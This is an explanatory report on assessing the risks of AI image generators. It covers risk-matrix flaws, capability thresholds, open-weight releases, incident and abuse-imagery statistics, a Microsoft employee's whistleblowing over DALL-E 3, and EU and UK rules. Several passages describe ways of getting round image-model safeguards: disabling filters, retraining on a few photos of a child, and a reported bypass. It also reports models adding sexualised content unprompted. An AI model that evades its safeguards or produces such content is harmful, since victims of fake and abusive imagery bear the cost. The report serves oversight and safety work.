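The service produces 120,000 stereotyped portrayals for every sexualised image of a real person, so the sexualised images are the bigger problem only if one of them is worse than 120,000 stereotyped portrayals.

In this matrix, each severity level counts as 100 times as bad as the one below, a ratio the assessor may never have thought about. Serious harm is three levels above negligible harm, so it counts as a million times as bad. On this scale, the sexualised images are about eight times as bad in total as the stereotypes. If each level were only ten times as bad as the one below, a serious harm would count as 1,000 negligible ones, and the stereotypes would be 120 times as bad as the sexualised images. The ranking changes when the ratio between levels is about 49.

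It also changes if the assessor moves the stereotypes up one level, which would be reasonable for a service that makes pictures for schools. On the original scale, the stereotypes would then do about 12 times as much harm as the sexualised images, but the matrix would show both as "high".

An assessor could also reject the whole calculation on the grounds that no number of brief irritations is as bad as one person's ruined reputation. In that case, the assessor should rank harms by severity first and use frequency only to order equally severe harms.

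Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that probability and outcome alone can't establish how large a risk is, because its size also depends on how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. In Wall's example, an organisation estimates what earthquakes might cost it over 20 years. With the same probabilities and costs, the calculation shows a significant risk if the organisation starts to regard costs as a loss at 20 units, but none if it does so only above about 27.8.

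Wall concludes that the colours of a matrix are meaningless unless the decision maker chose them. Leaving the choice to the decision maker works for an organisation managing its own losses, but an image provider would be deciding how much harm other people should bear. It should at least publish how it weighs one harm against another, for example "we treat one sexualised image of a real person as equal to a million stereotyped portrayals", so that the people affected can object.

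### Cox's critique

The best-known attack on risk matrices is Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which argues that they can be "worse than useless". In Cox's example, probability and consequence both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each axis at 0.5. Hazards below 0.5 on both axes are low, those above it on one axis are medium, and those above it on both are high. The hazards all lie on the line

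probability = 0.75 − consequence

so the worse ones are less likely. The expected loss is probability times consequence.

| Probability | Consequence | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every "low" hazard on the line is worse than every "medium" one. A hazard is rated low when its consequence is between 0.25 and 0.5. The expected loss is 0.125 at both ends of that range and higher in between, while everywhere else on the line it is below 0.125. A manager who deals with the medium hazards first would therefore do better by choosing the order at random.

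The example works only if severe hazards are rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this to be common, because people work hardest to prevent severe harms. It is plausible for image services, where providers filter sexual images heavily and often do much less about stereotypes.

It is less clear how often matrices fail this badly in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian frequency data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, in that those rated medium had higher calculated risks than those rated low. It made an error only when the researchers added four invented hazards. It rated two of these medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while it rated a real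 virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low.

The result is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from one set of 12 hazards, and the researchers assigned the severities themselves. Their wide, tenfold levels probably also contributed to the result. Cox's example instead divides its scale evenly, so consequences of 0.01 and 0.49 fall in the same half.

Wide levels have their own drawback, which Cox calls range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. Vatanpour and colleagues gave a low rating to infections that differed by a factor of 1,000. In the image service's matrix, a fix that removed 90% of the stereotyped portrayals would leave 1.75 million a year and the rating would still be medium, so an engineering team judged by its ratings would have little reason to build it.

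The top likelihood level is especially crude because it has no upper limit. Krisper retells another of Cox's examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are frequent enough for the top likelihood level of a US military standard, so the bigger spill gets the higher rating. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Stereotyped portrayals resemble the small leak because each one can do little harm, but they occur often enough for the harm to add up.

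Splitting up a hazard can also lower its rating. If the assessor lists sexualised images of celebrities, colleagues and former partners separately, and each makes up a third of the 146 cases, all three fall below 100 a year and drop from high to medium, even though the service is no safer. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in an international standard that ratings can't be added up, so the assessor can't tell from three medium ratings whether the total is high. Assessors should therefore settle the list of hazards before rating them.

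### Colouring the cells

Some errors come from carelessly assigned ratings and are easy to prevent. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), from the project management blog Eight to Late, explains the rules Cox derived. At minimum, every hazard with the top rating (red) must be a larger risk than every hazard with the bottom rating (green).

It follows that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If they did share an edge, the line through all the points with the same risk as the middle of that edge would slope downwards, because a more severe hazard has to be less likely to carry the same risk. The line would therefore cut through both cells, so some points in the green cell would have a higher risk than some in the red cell.

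The lowest row and the leftmost column also can't contain red cells, because their cells extend down to zero likelihood or zero severity and so always include some very small risks. The image service's matrix follows both rules, whether "red" means only "very high" or includes "high".

These rules protect only the comparison between the extremes. A medium hazard can still be smaller than a low one, as in Cox's example.

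### Screening, ranges and absolute limits

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends abandoning them. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep them, as long as they inform decisions but don't determine them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* similarly describes the matrix as a screening tool that helps decide which issues need treatment first.

A matrix is best used for screening, but it can still miss serious risks. In Cox's example, a screener who dismissed everything rated low would dismiss the largest risks. A cautious assessor therefore calculates the expected harm for a sample of the low-rated hazards before dropping any of them.

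For the important hazards, an assessor should also replace single numbers with ranges. Krisper proposes simulating many combinations of plausible values. Suppose the image service's staff are 90% confident that users attempt sexualised images of real people once in every 10,000 to 200,000 requests, and that 0.5% to 3% of attempts succeed. Combining the two lowest rates gives 18 images a year, and the two highest give 2,190. Both estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is about 35 to 1,150 images a year.

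There is then about a one in four chance that the true figure is below 100 a year, which would make the right rating medium. The assessor should report "high, possibly medium" and explain that the main uncertainty is how often people try. A careful count of attempts in the service's logs would help more than better testing of the filters.

One hazard can also lead to harms of differing severity. A user may delete a sexualised picture without showing it to anyone, send it to three friends or post it where thousands see it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) scores each forecast, such as one for heavy rain in Sydney, separately for each severity column. An image assessor could similarly estimate how many of the 146 pictures lead to each kind of harm. The assessor should keep these cases under one hazard and show their combined harm beside them, to avoid repeating the splitting problem.

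Some harms need an absolute limit rather than a rating in the matrix. A provider may consider child sexual abuse imagery unacceptable however rarely it appears, but Cox's rules don't allow the top rating in the lowest likelihood row, so a consistent matrix can't represent that judgement. The provider could, for example, commit in advance to suspending the feature after one confirmed image until engineers have found and fixed the cause. Setting such a limit doesn't imply that the risk is zero, which no test could establish.

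### Published ratings of image generators

Families and businesses choosing an image generator can consult outside ratings. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, launched its AI ratings in November 2023. According to HubSpot, the nonprofit gave DALL-E 2 two stars out of five, partly for "a tendency toward objectification and sexualization". Common Sense Media now assigns a risk level for each of eight principles, such as putting people first, and these inform an overall level. It describes the assessment as combining the likelihood of harm with the estimated consequences, which makes it a form of risk matrix.

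Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Stable Diffusion, last updated in August 2024, rated its overall risk "high". The model repeatedly produced racial and gender stereotypes, even when the reviewers told it to avoid them, and sexualised pictures of women in response to prompts about women at work. The reviewers also noted that people had made child sexual abuse images with the model and sold them, and that anyone could remove its protections because its weights were public.

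The reasons are good, but the review gives no frequencies, so readers can't tell how close Stable Diffusion was to a lower or higher level. Stability AI supplied no information for the assessment, and the reviewers don't say which version they tested. An assessor with an absolute limit on child sexual abuse imagery would have given the model the worst available rating without considering anything else.

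Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "high risk" for teenagers and found that OpenAI's video generator Sora posed unacceptable risks to them. ChatGPT's rating covers the whole chatbot, and one of the main concerns was teenagers using it for emotional support, so the rating doesn't mean that ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion are equally dangerous.

The organisation reviewed xAI's Grok in January 2026. According to the press report *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*, reviewers used teenage test accounts on the mobile app, the website and X from November to 22 January, and their tests included image and video generation. After a public outcry, xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, but those subscribers could still remove the clothing from photographs of real people. Such a restriction may reduce the number of victims, but it does not make each case less severe.

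Credo AI, a company that helps businesses manage AI risks, took a different approach in its profile of Midjourney, last updated in July 2023. The profile shows which common risks apply to Midjourney and which the company has addressed, "but not necessarily eliminated". Credo AI's analysts consider nine standard risks, using public documents and, where possible, technical tests, according to *Our Methodology for Developing the Profiles*.

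A business can use such a profile to draw up questions for the supplier, but not to decide which risk matters most, because it counts both weak and strong safeguards as steps to address a risk. The method also depends on what the supplier discloses. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives Midjourney 0 for disclosing how it acquires its training data, because the company provided no information. If a company publishes nothing, an analyst who relies on documents can't tell whether it has addressed its risks.

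### Hazard analysis for a particular use

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model for every possible use, just as aviation authorities don't certify a generic aircraft. The proposed solution comes from self-driving cars, where engineers define the conditions under which a system is supposed to work properly, called its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a snowy city.

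For AI, the assessor first specifies the application, then considers the people involved, how harm could arise, the protected characteristics (such as race or disability) and the assets at stake. The assessor looks for hazards in each combination of these and gives each hazard its own row in a table. The assessor then rates the hazard, proposes a remedy and rates the hazard again, repeating these steps until no undesirable risk remains.

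A row for a hypothetical image service in schools might contain the following, with ratings from the matrix above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Art lessons in several thousand schools |
| People involved | Pupils aged 13 to 15, and their classmates |
| Route | Uploaded photographs |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability |
| Assets | Photographs of pupils |
| Hazard | A pupil puts a disabled classmate into a humiliating scene |
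| Rating before the remedy | Moderate severity, 12,000 times a year: high |
| Remedy | Reject uploads that contain faces |
| Rating after the remedy | Moderate severity, 60 times a year: medium |

This is more useful to a school than a single rating for the model because it identifies the victim and a remedy. The same remedy would ruin a portrait-retouching service, which supports Khlaaf's case for assessing each use separately.

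The method's main gap is in estimating likelihood, which Khlaaf says is beyond the paper's scope and would need new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. The example's figures of 12,000 and 60 are invented, and a real assessor would have little better evidence before release. Working through every combination also takes a lot of time, so a provider with hundreds of business customers would probably have to leave much of the work to them.

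### Capability thresholds

The most extreme harms, such as an image generator helping someone make a biological weapon, may never occur often enough for anyone to estimate their frequency. Developers therefore often use capability thresholds, which specify what a model would have to be able to do before certain safeguards become necessary. Setting a threshold doesn't require estimating how many people would try to misuse the model.

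In 2023, OpenAI's testers asked DALL-E 3 for diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They judged the risk minimal because the pictures were scientifically inaccurate, the service refused some requests, and an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to get.

OpenAI reached a more cautious conclusion about Images 2.0 in April 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had no evidence of meaningful risk in the last two areas, since an image model can't write and run code. For the first, staff tried to generate infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins, then asked a bioweapons expert to check them. In a few cases, the expert judged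 the pictures accurate enough that they might help.

OpenAI then set its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. It wrote a biological safety policy for images and had its monitor apply the policy to every input and output. It also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

The two findings are compatible because the 2023 judgement was about the overall risk, whereas in 2026 OpenAI acted on what the model could do. Materials and equipment may be just as hard to get as they were in 2023, even though the pictures are no longer reliably wrong. OpenAI's "High" describes a capability, unlike "high" in a risk matrix or in Common Sense Media's ratings, and OpenAI did not claim that an attack was likely.

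In the image service's matrix, a biological attack would be rated extreme in severity and probably less than once a year in likelihood. That would make it a medium risk, the same as the stereotyped portrayals. The lowest likelihood level covers both once in two years and once in a million years, and the highest severity level covers both one death and 100,000. A threshold is better suited to such a harm because it leads to action without anyone having to make up a frequency.

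However, a threshold can rest on little evidence. OpenAI mentions one expert and "limited cases", without saying how many pictures the expert saw or what share were accurate. It also doesn't say whether a novice could have learned the same things from a textbook or a chatbot, so the pictures may have added little. OpenAI was still sensible to set the safeguards high, because underestimating the risk could do enormous harm.

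OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category and reported that its recall and precision were comparable to those of its safeguards for text, but it published neither figure. That many images would have been enough to estimate a recall of around 90% to within about two percentage points, and publishing the estimate would have let outsiders judge how much of the risk remained.

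## Deciding on release and checking the ratings against real use

Once the hazards have ratings, someone at the provider has to decide whether to release the service, release it without certain features, limit access to it, or delay it. Before the launch, that person should write down what evidence would change the decision.

| Choice | When it fits | Evidence it needs | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
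| Release | Every risk is acceptable, even at the top of its estimated range | Tests of the finished service on hostile and realistic prompts | More harm than the range allows, or an evasion that engineers can't quickly stop |
| Release without a feature | One feature causes most of a serious risk | The same tests with the feature off, including attempts to get the same picture another way | The repaired feature passes the tests it failed, or users get the same pictures without it |
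| Limited access | The main uncertainty is what users will do | A trial group that resembles the public, and a numerical target for admitting more people | The trial misses the target |
| Delay | A serious risk affects the whole service, or a test has breached an absolute limit | A specific failure and a plausible repair | The repaired version passes tests that its engineers haven't seen |

The staff of the hypothetical service in the last section estimated that users would obtain between 35 and 1,150 sexualised images of real people a year, and rated the risk "high, possibly medium". If nine in ten of those images start from an uploaded photograph, rejecting uploads that show faces would cut the range to about 4 to 115 a year, almost all of which would be rated medium. But if half the people who can't upload a photograph find another way to make the images, the range would still be about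 19 to 630, and the rating would hardly change.

A limited trial is better at measuring how often people attempt a rare misuse than how often they succeed. Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 images a day for 30 days. If users try to make a sexualised image of a real person once in 50,000 requests, the trial would include about 12 attempts, enough to show whether an estimate of the attempt rate is wrong by a factor of ten. But if only 1% of attempts succeed, there is an 89% chance that the trial produces no such image, so finding none is very weak evidence that the filters work. The trial users may also behave better than the public, as OpenAI's first 400 DALL-E 2 users probably did.

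### Releasing the weights

A provider can reverse a release decision only while it controls the model. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so before publishing them the provider has to consider anything people might do with the model over several years, including with tools that don't exist yet.

The developer should test the model with its filters off, because users can switch them off. For explicit pornography from Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, Zhang and colleagues measured 97.6% without an image filter and 17.2% with one, and the first figure is the relevant one.

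The developer should also test how easily people could retrain the model. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that people with little technical skill can adapt a model to make realistic fakes of a particular child, with as few as 20 pictures and in as little as 15 minutes. If the developer has removed a dangerous ability, its testers should find out how much time and money it would take to restore that ability, using a legal substitute for the forbidden content.

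Removing harmful pictures before training is harder to undo than a filter, but the screening can be very inaccurate. In 2025 Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models, and reported 1,098,047 cases of suspected child sexual abuse imagery to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). After human review, Amazon judged 99.60% of them to be false alarms, which leaves about 4,400. This many false alarms does little damage to training, since the developer loses only some harmless pictures. A developer of open-weight models has good reason to accept false alarms, because it can't add a filter to other people's copies later.

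### DALL-E 2 and its imitators

A developer that keeps its weights private can still influence what others release. In a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that OpenAI shared responsibility for the harm people did with Stable Diffusion, even though Stability AI had released it.

Casper and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's safeguards seemed to work on its own service. But OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and had published many details of its method, which made imitations easier to fund and build. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration for Stable Diffusion, which it supplied with a safety filter that users could disable. It planned to give the weights only to approved applicants at first, but somebody leaked them a few days early. All this took less than five months. Casper and colleagues considered it foreseeable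 because other developers had already copied GPT-3, yet OpenAI's risk document barely mentioned imitation.

They proposed three conditions for responsible development:

- The model has a narrow function that users can't easily widen.
- The developer limits access, including access to details that would let others replicate the model.
- The developer sets out all the costs and benefits and argues that the benefits are greater.

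In their view, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion failed the third condition, because they saw no fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment.

Readers challenged both the benefits and the harms in this comparison. One said the technology would benefit artists, game developers, interior designers and people who can't afford paid software, and preferred laws against misuse to holding it back. Another asked for evidence that sexual fakes had become easier to make, since anyone could already paste a head onto a pornographic photograph. One of the post's sources had called Stable Diffusion's results too rough to fool anybody. The post's writers replied that this source had appeared two days after the model's release, and that newer tools needed only three to five pictures of a person to generate new images of them.

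The first reader was right that entertainment is too narrow a description of the benefits. Later evidence supports the paper's claim about how easy it is to make fakes. Li and colleagues found that when they could identify the software behind a sexual fake in their collection of incidents, it used an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

The claim that OpenAI's publication caused this is weaker. Researchers had published latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021, about four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The announcement probably attracted money and attention to the field, but nobody knows whether it made the imitators appear weeks or years sooner. Casper and colleagues themselves thought generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but objected that they had come too soon. An assessor should still list imitation as a hazard and ask how much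 work each published detail would save a competitor.

### Marginal risk

The question of whether sexual fakes had become easier to make concerns marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose a developer publishes a better model, and people use it to make 4,000 sexual fakes in its first year. If they would have made 3,500 of those with existing open models anyway, the release added 500 fakes. It may also have made the other 3,500 more convincing and therefore more harmful, which a count of fakes would not show.

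An experiment can help estimate a model's marginal risk, even though nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. Testers could ask two groups of novices to make pictures of a consenting volunteer in an invented scene, give the new model to only one group, and compare how long each group takes and how many viewers its pictures fool. If the new model cuts the work from two hours to two minutes, its marginal risk is probably substantial.

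Developers can also misuse comparisons with existing tools. If ten developers in turn each add 5% to the existing harm and call the increase negligible, total harm rises by 63%. A developer should therefore compare its model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the latest competitor.

### Updating the likelihood after release

After release, the assessor can start replacing estimates with counts. Before launch, the hypothetical service's staff estimated that people would attempt sexualised images of real people once per 10,000 to 200,000 requests, and that 0.5% to 3% of attempts would succeed. Suppose they launch with photo uploads enabled, and the moderation logs record 3,000 attempts among the first month's 60 million requests.

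That is one attempt in 20,000 requests, or 36,500 a year. If the estimated success rates are right, users obtain about 180 to 1,100 of these images a year. The whole range is now above 100, so the rating changes from "high, possibly medium" to "high".

The logs contain only the attempts the monitor recognised. If human reviewers find that it recognises 80% of all attempts, the range rises to about 230 to 1,370.

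The success rate is harder to check. If users obtain 200 such images a year, that is only one in every 3.65 million images, so a random sample of 20,000 would almost certainly contain none. Reviewers will learn more by sampling from riskier groups, such as images that accounts with earlier blocked requests made from uploaded photographs. They then have to weight the results, because these groups are not typical of the whole service.

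User reports give a minimum number of cases. Six confirmed reports in the first month would mean at least 73 cases a year, or 730 if one victim in ten finds the picture and complains. That is consistent with the logs. Forty confirmed reports would suggest about 4,900 cases a year at the same complaint rate, far above the range, and the assessor should then find out what the earlier tests missed. Victims are often not users, so people need to be able to complain without an account.

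### Incident databases

A provider's logs can't record what people do with pictures outside the service, or with downloaded models. Incident databases cover some of these cases. Li and colleagues combined two databases whose entries people submit and review, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault.

Two of the researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two affected groups, up to two harms and every contributing failure. When a report didn't say whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed the worst case, so the results may overstate severity.

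Text generators accounted for 219 incidents, image generators for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49. The other 62 involved more than one type of output. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%) and was the most common failure for every type of output except text. Failed safety guardrails contributed to only 13.

Li and colleagues warn that these numbers probably don't reflect real frequencies. Deepfakes are sensational and easy to understand, so people may report them too often, while companies have little incentive to publicise faults in their safeguards. The small number of reported guardrail failures is therefore weak evidence that guardrails seldom fail. Harms that build up slowly are also largely missing, because both databases define an incident as a single event.

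This can badly distort a likelihood rating. Li and colleagues recorded sexualisation in 46 incidents and stereotyping in 12. In the hypothetical service, stereotyped portrayals outnumber sexualised images of real people by 120,000 to one, so an assessor who took likelihoods from the database would wrongly rate sexualisation as more likely than stereotyping.

One entry can also cover any number of pictures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 179* covers biased output from DALL-E 2 in general. It cites three reports, including OpenAI's own risk document.

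Automated collections need even more checking. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories. The monitor's entry *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* describes an experiment at Johns Hopkins University, but the monitor classified it as harm that had already happened. Li and colleagues excluded this monitor, partly because nobody curates it by hand.

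Incident databases are most useful for finding hazards assessors have overlooked. They can't show how often incidents occur, because nobody knows how many images people made or how many incidents went unreported.

### Counts of AI-generated abuse imagery

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

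bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times the 2025 rate but only about 1.8 times the 2024 rate. An assessor who compared 2026 only with 2025 would overestimate the longer-term growth.

The counts also depend on whether analysts can recognise a generated picture. According to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026), they label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says so. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF says that in 2025 such pictures no longer had the overly polished look analysts once associated with them. Better generators could therefore make the count fall while the problem grows, and this may explain part of the drop in 2025.

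Victim-support services have evidence from the people harmed. Since 2025, Report Remove, a British helpline run by the IWF and Childline, has let children say whether they think a sexual picture of them is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026. Reports in which analysts confirmed illegal imagery rose from 221 to 268.

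The monthly rate has more than doubled, but some of that increase may be because more people know about the helpline. If the new question was added partway through 2025, that year's figure is also too low for a fair comparison. The reports cover all kinds of digital manipulation, and many victims never contact a helpline.

A raw count of reports can be badly misleading. In the US, NCMEC's *The work never stops* counts more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, mostly from a scan of its training data, and contained no actionable information.

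Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, says that at least 78% of the reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse imagery. Newspaper coverage had given readers the opposite impression. The centre described Amazon's reports as matches to known abuse images of real victims, but Amazon's later review found that nearly all the reports from its scan were false alarms.

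Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, compared with 4,700 in 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that these are tips rather than separate victims or images, and that many don't establish what part AI played. The total including Amazon's reports would suggest that the problem had grown more than 300-fold in two years. Without them, the increase is about 85-fold, though even that doesn't measure how many images people generated.

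A provider can compare these counts with its own logs, although none of them shows how often a particular service produced abuse imagery. If outside reports double while logged attempts stay flat, the monitor may be missing a new kind of attempt.

### Microsoft's image generator

An employee's report can also show that a rating is wrong. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft who didn't work on the company's image generator, tested it and the underlying DALL-E 3 model in his own time. The dates below come from GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt* and from the letters Jones published with *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024).

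| Date | What Jones did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Reported a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards to his managers and Microsoft's security incident system | The security staff closed the case that day and referred him to OpenAI |
| 9 December | Reported it through OpenAI's website | He received no reply |
| 14 December | Published a letter asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 | He deleted it after his manager passed on a demand from Microsoft's legal department |
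| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to two US senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | Microsoft and OpenAI said his technique did not bypass their safety filters |
| 14 February | Called for the product's withdrawal in an internal post, which received over 70,000 views | The product stayed available |
| 6 March | Wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator | The FTC confirmed receipt, and Microsoft had blocked some prompts by 8 March |

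The account of what happened inside Microsoft comes mainly from Jones. Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its internal channels, and that a senior product leader had passed his findings to OpenAI, which investigated immediately.

Jones claimed that people could get around the safeguards, which both companies denied. He also claimed that Microsoft's product, Copilot Designer, added harmful content to innocent requests. For example, a request for a picture of a car accident sometimes produced a sexualised woman beside the car. The companies' denial doesn't answer this second claim, because users don't have to bypass a filter to get a picture it isn't designed to stop.

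The second claim has better evidence. OpenAI's system card had already described the same tendency in an early version of DALL-E 3, and CNBC found that the prompts Jones had used still worked, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Jones also sent the board more than 200 examples, but these don't establish a rate, and he doesn't say in his letters how many pictures he generated to find them.

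Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". In risk assessment terms, he was disputing both how likely harm was and the assumption about who would see the pictures.

Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems (O'Brien, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, 2024). OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT could therefore not replace tests of Microsoft's service.

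By 8 March, Microsoft had blocked several of the reported prompts, including phrases from both sides of the American abortion debate. The tool also refused to show children with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. A spokesperson told CNBC that Microsoft was "putting additional controls in place", according to Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts*. The tool still generated images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

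Blocking particular phrases was a quick fix, but it could stop someone from making a legitimate poster about abortion, and it did not change the model's tendency to add harmful details.

### Getting an employee's report to the right people

Jones reported that emails to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went to five employees, that senders received no tracking number, and that there was no known deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports to the product team. If this is accurate, the people who could have changed the product might never have seen his findings.

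A better route would take a report through these steps:

1. The employee submits the prompt, the pictures, the version and the number of attempts through one form, and receives a tracking number.
2. A reviewer sends the report to both the product team and the person responsible for the risk rating. If another company made the model, the reviewer forwards it there too, but keeps the case open.
3. Within a week, testers repeat the request on the current service and measure how often the fault occurs.
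4. The person responsible compares the result with the likelihood on file. A result outside the estimated range automatically reopens the rating and the release decision.
5. The employee learns the outcome and can appeal to someone outside the product team, with protection against retaliation.

By 14 February, Jones had given the Office of Responsible AI pictures showing that a request for a car accident could produce a sexualised woman. Testers could have generated 1,000 pictures from the same request. If 20 had contained a sexualised woman, the rate would have been 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. At 1,000 such requests a day, a 2% rate would mean about 7,300 faulty pictures a year. Microsoft could have compared this number with its existing estimate and reconsidered whether the app was suitable for children.

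## What regulators and public standards require

Shane Jones could only ask Microsoft to reconsider its rating. In the EU and the UK, some companies now have a legal duty to assess the risks of their services, and a regulator can fine them for doing so badly. The duty depends heavily on how people share the generated images, so two services that run the same image model can have very different obligations.

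### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess "systemic risks" once a year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The second requirement matters more for image generators because one new editing feature can suddenly change the risks.

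The assessment has to cover:

- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination
- effects on public debate, elections and public security
- effects on gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider the severity and probability of each risk, but it chooses the scale for rating them. It then has to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit every year, and publish both the assessment and the audit, except for confidential details.

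The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Newly designated companies have four months to comply, so OpenAI's first assessment is due around the end of the year. Whether it must cover the image generator probably depends on what counts as part of the designated service, which is also disputed in the Grok case below.

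A website that only generates pictures is neither a platform nor a search engine, no matter how many people use it. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* makes this point about "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers models and AI systems directly. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a text-to-image model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations.

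The Act requires a risk assessment only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if more than 10²⁵ operations were used in training. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Few image-only models are likely to reach this threshold, but a large chatbot model with a built-in image generator could.

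Even then, the assessment might include little about images. The code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks too, but a company could assess those four at length and cover fake sexual images only briefly.

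A separate rule requires providers to mark generated images in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Marking could help a newspaper reject a fake photograph of a riot, but it does much less to help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a nude image of her that they already know is fake.

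### The UK Online Safety Act and Ofcom's risk levels

The UK's Online Safety Act applies mainly to services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. Providers of content-sharing and search services must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, and another of the risks to children if children are likely to use the service. They must carry out a further assessment before making any significant change to the service's design or operation.

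Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tells providers to rate 17 kinds of illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate image abuse, as high, medium, low or negligible risk. The rating combines likelihood and impact, so the critique of risk matrices also applies to it. Every provider should use evidence such as user complaints and past incidents, and large providers should usually add product tests or outside expertise. Providers must keep a written record, and the largest services must publish a summary.

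Ofcom's codes recommend more safeguards for services with a medium or high risk, so a company can save money by rating its own risk as low. This gives regulators a good reason to check low ratings first. A provider whose estimate spans two levels should enter the higher one and write the range beside it.

Many image generators fall outside these duties. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. If it can generate pornography, the provider needs age checks but doesn't necessarily have to assess the risk of illegal images.

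### NIST's voluntary profile

NIST's profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, lists 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions for governing, identifying, measuring and managing them. These include testing before release, tracking where content came from and disclosing incidents. An assessor can use the actions as a checklist, but the profile sets no pass mark.

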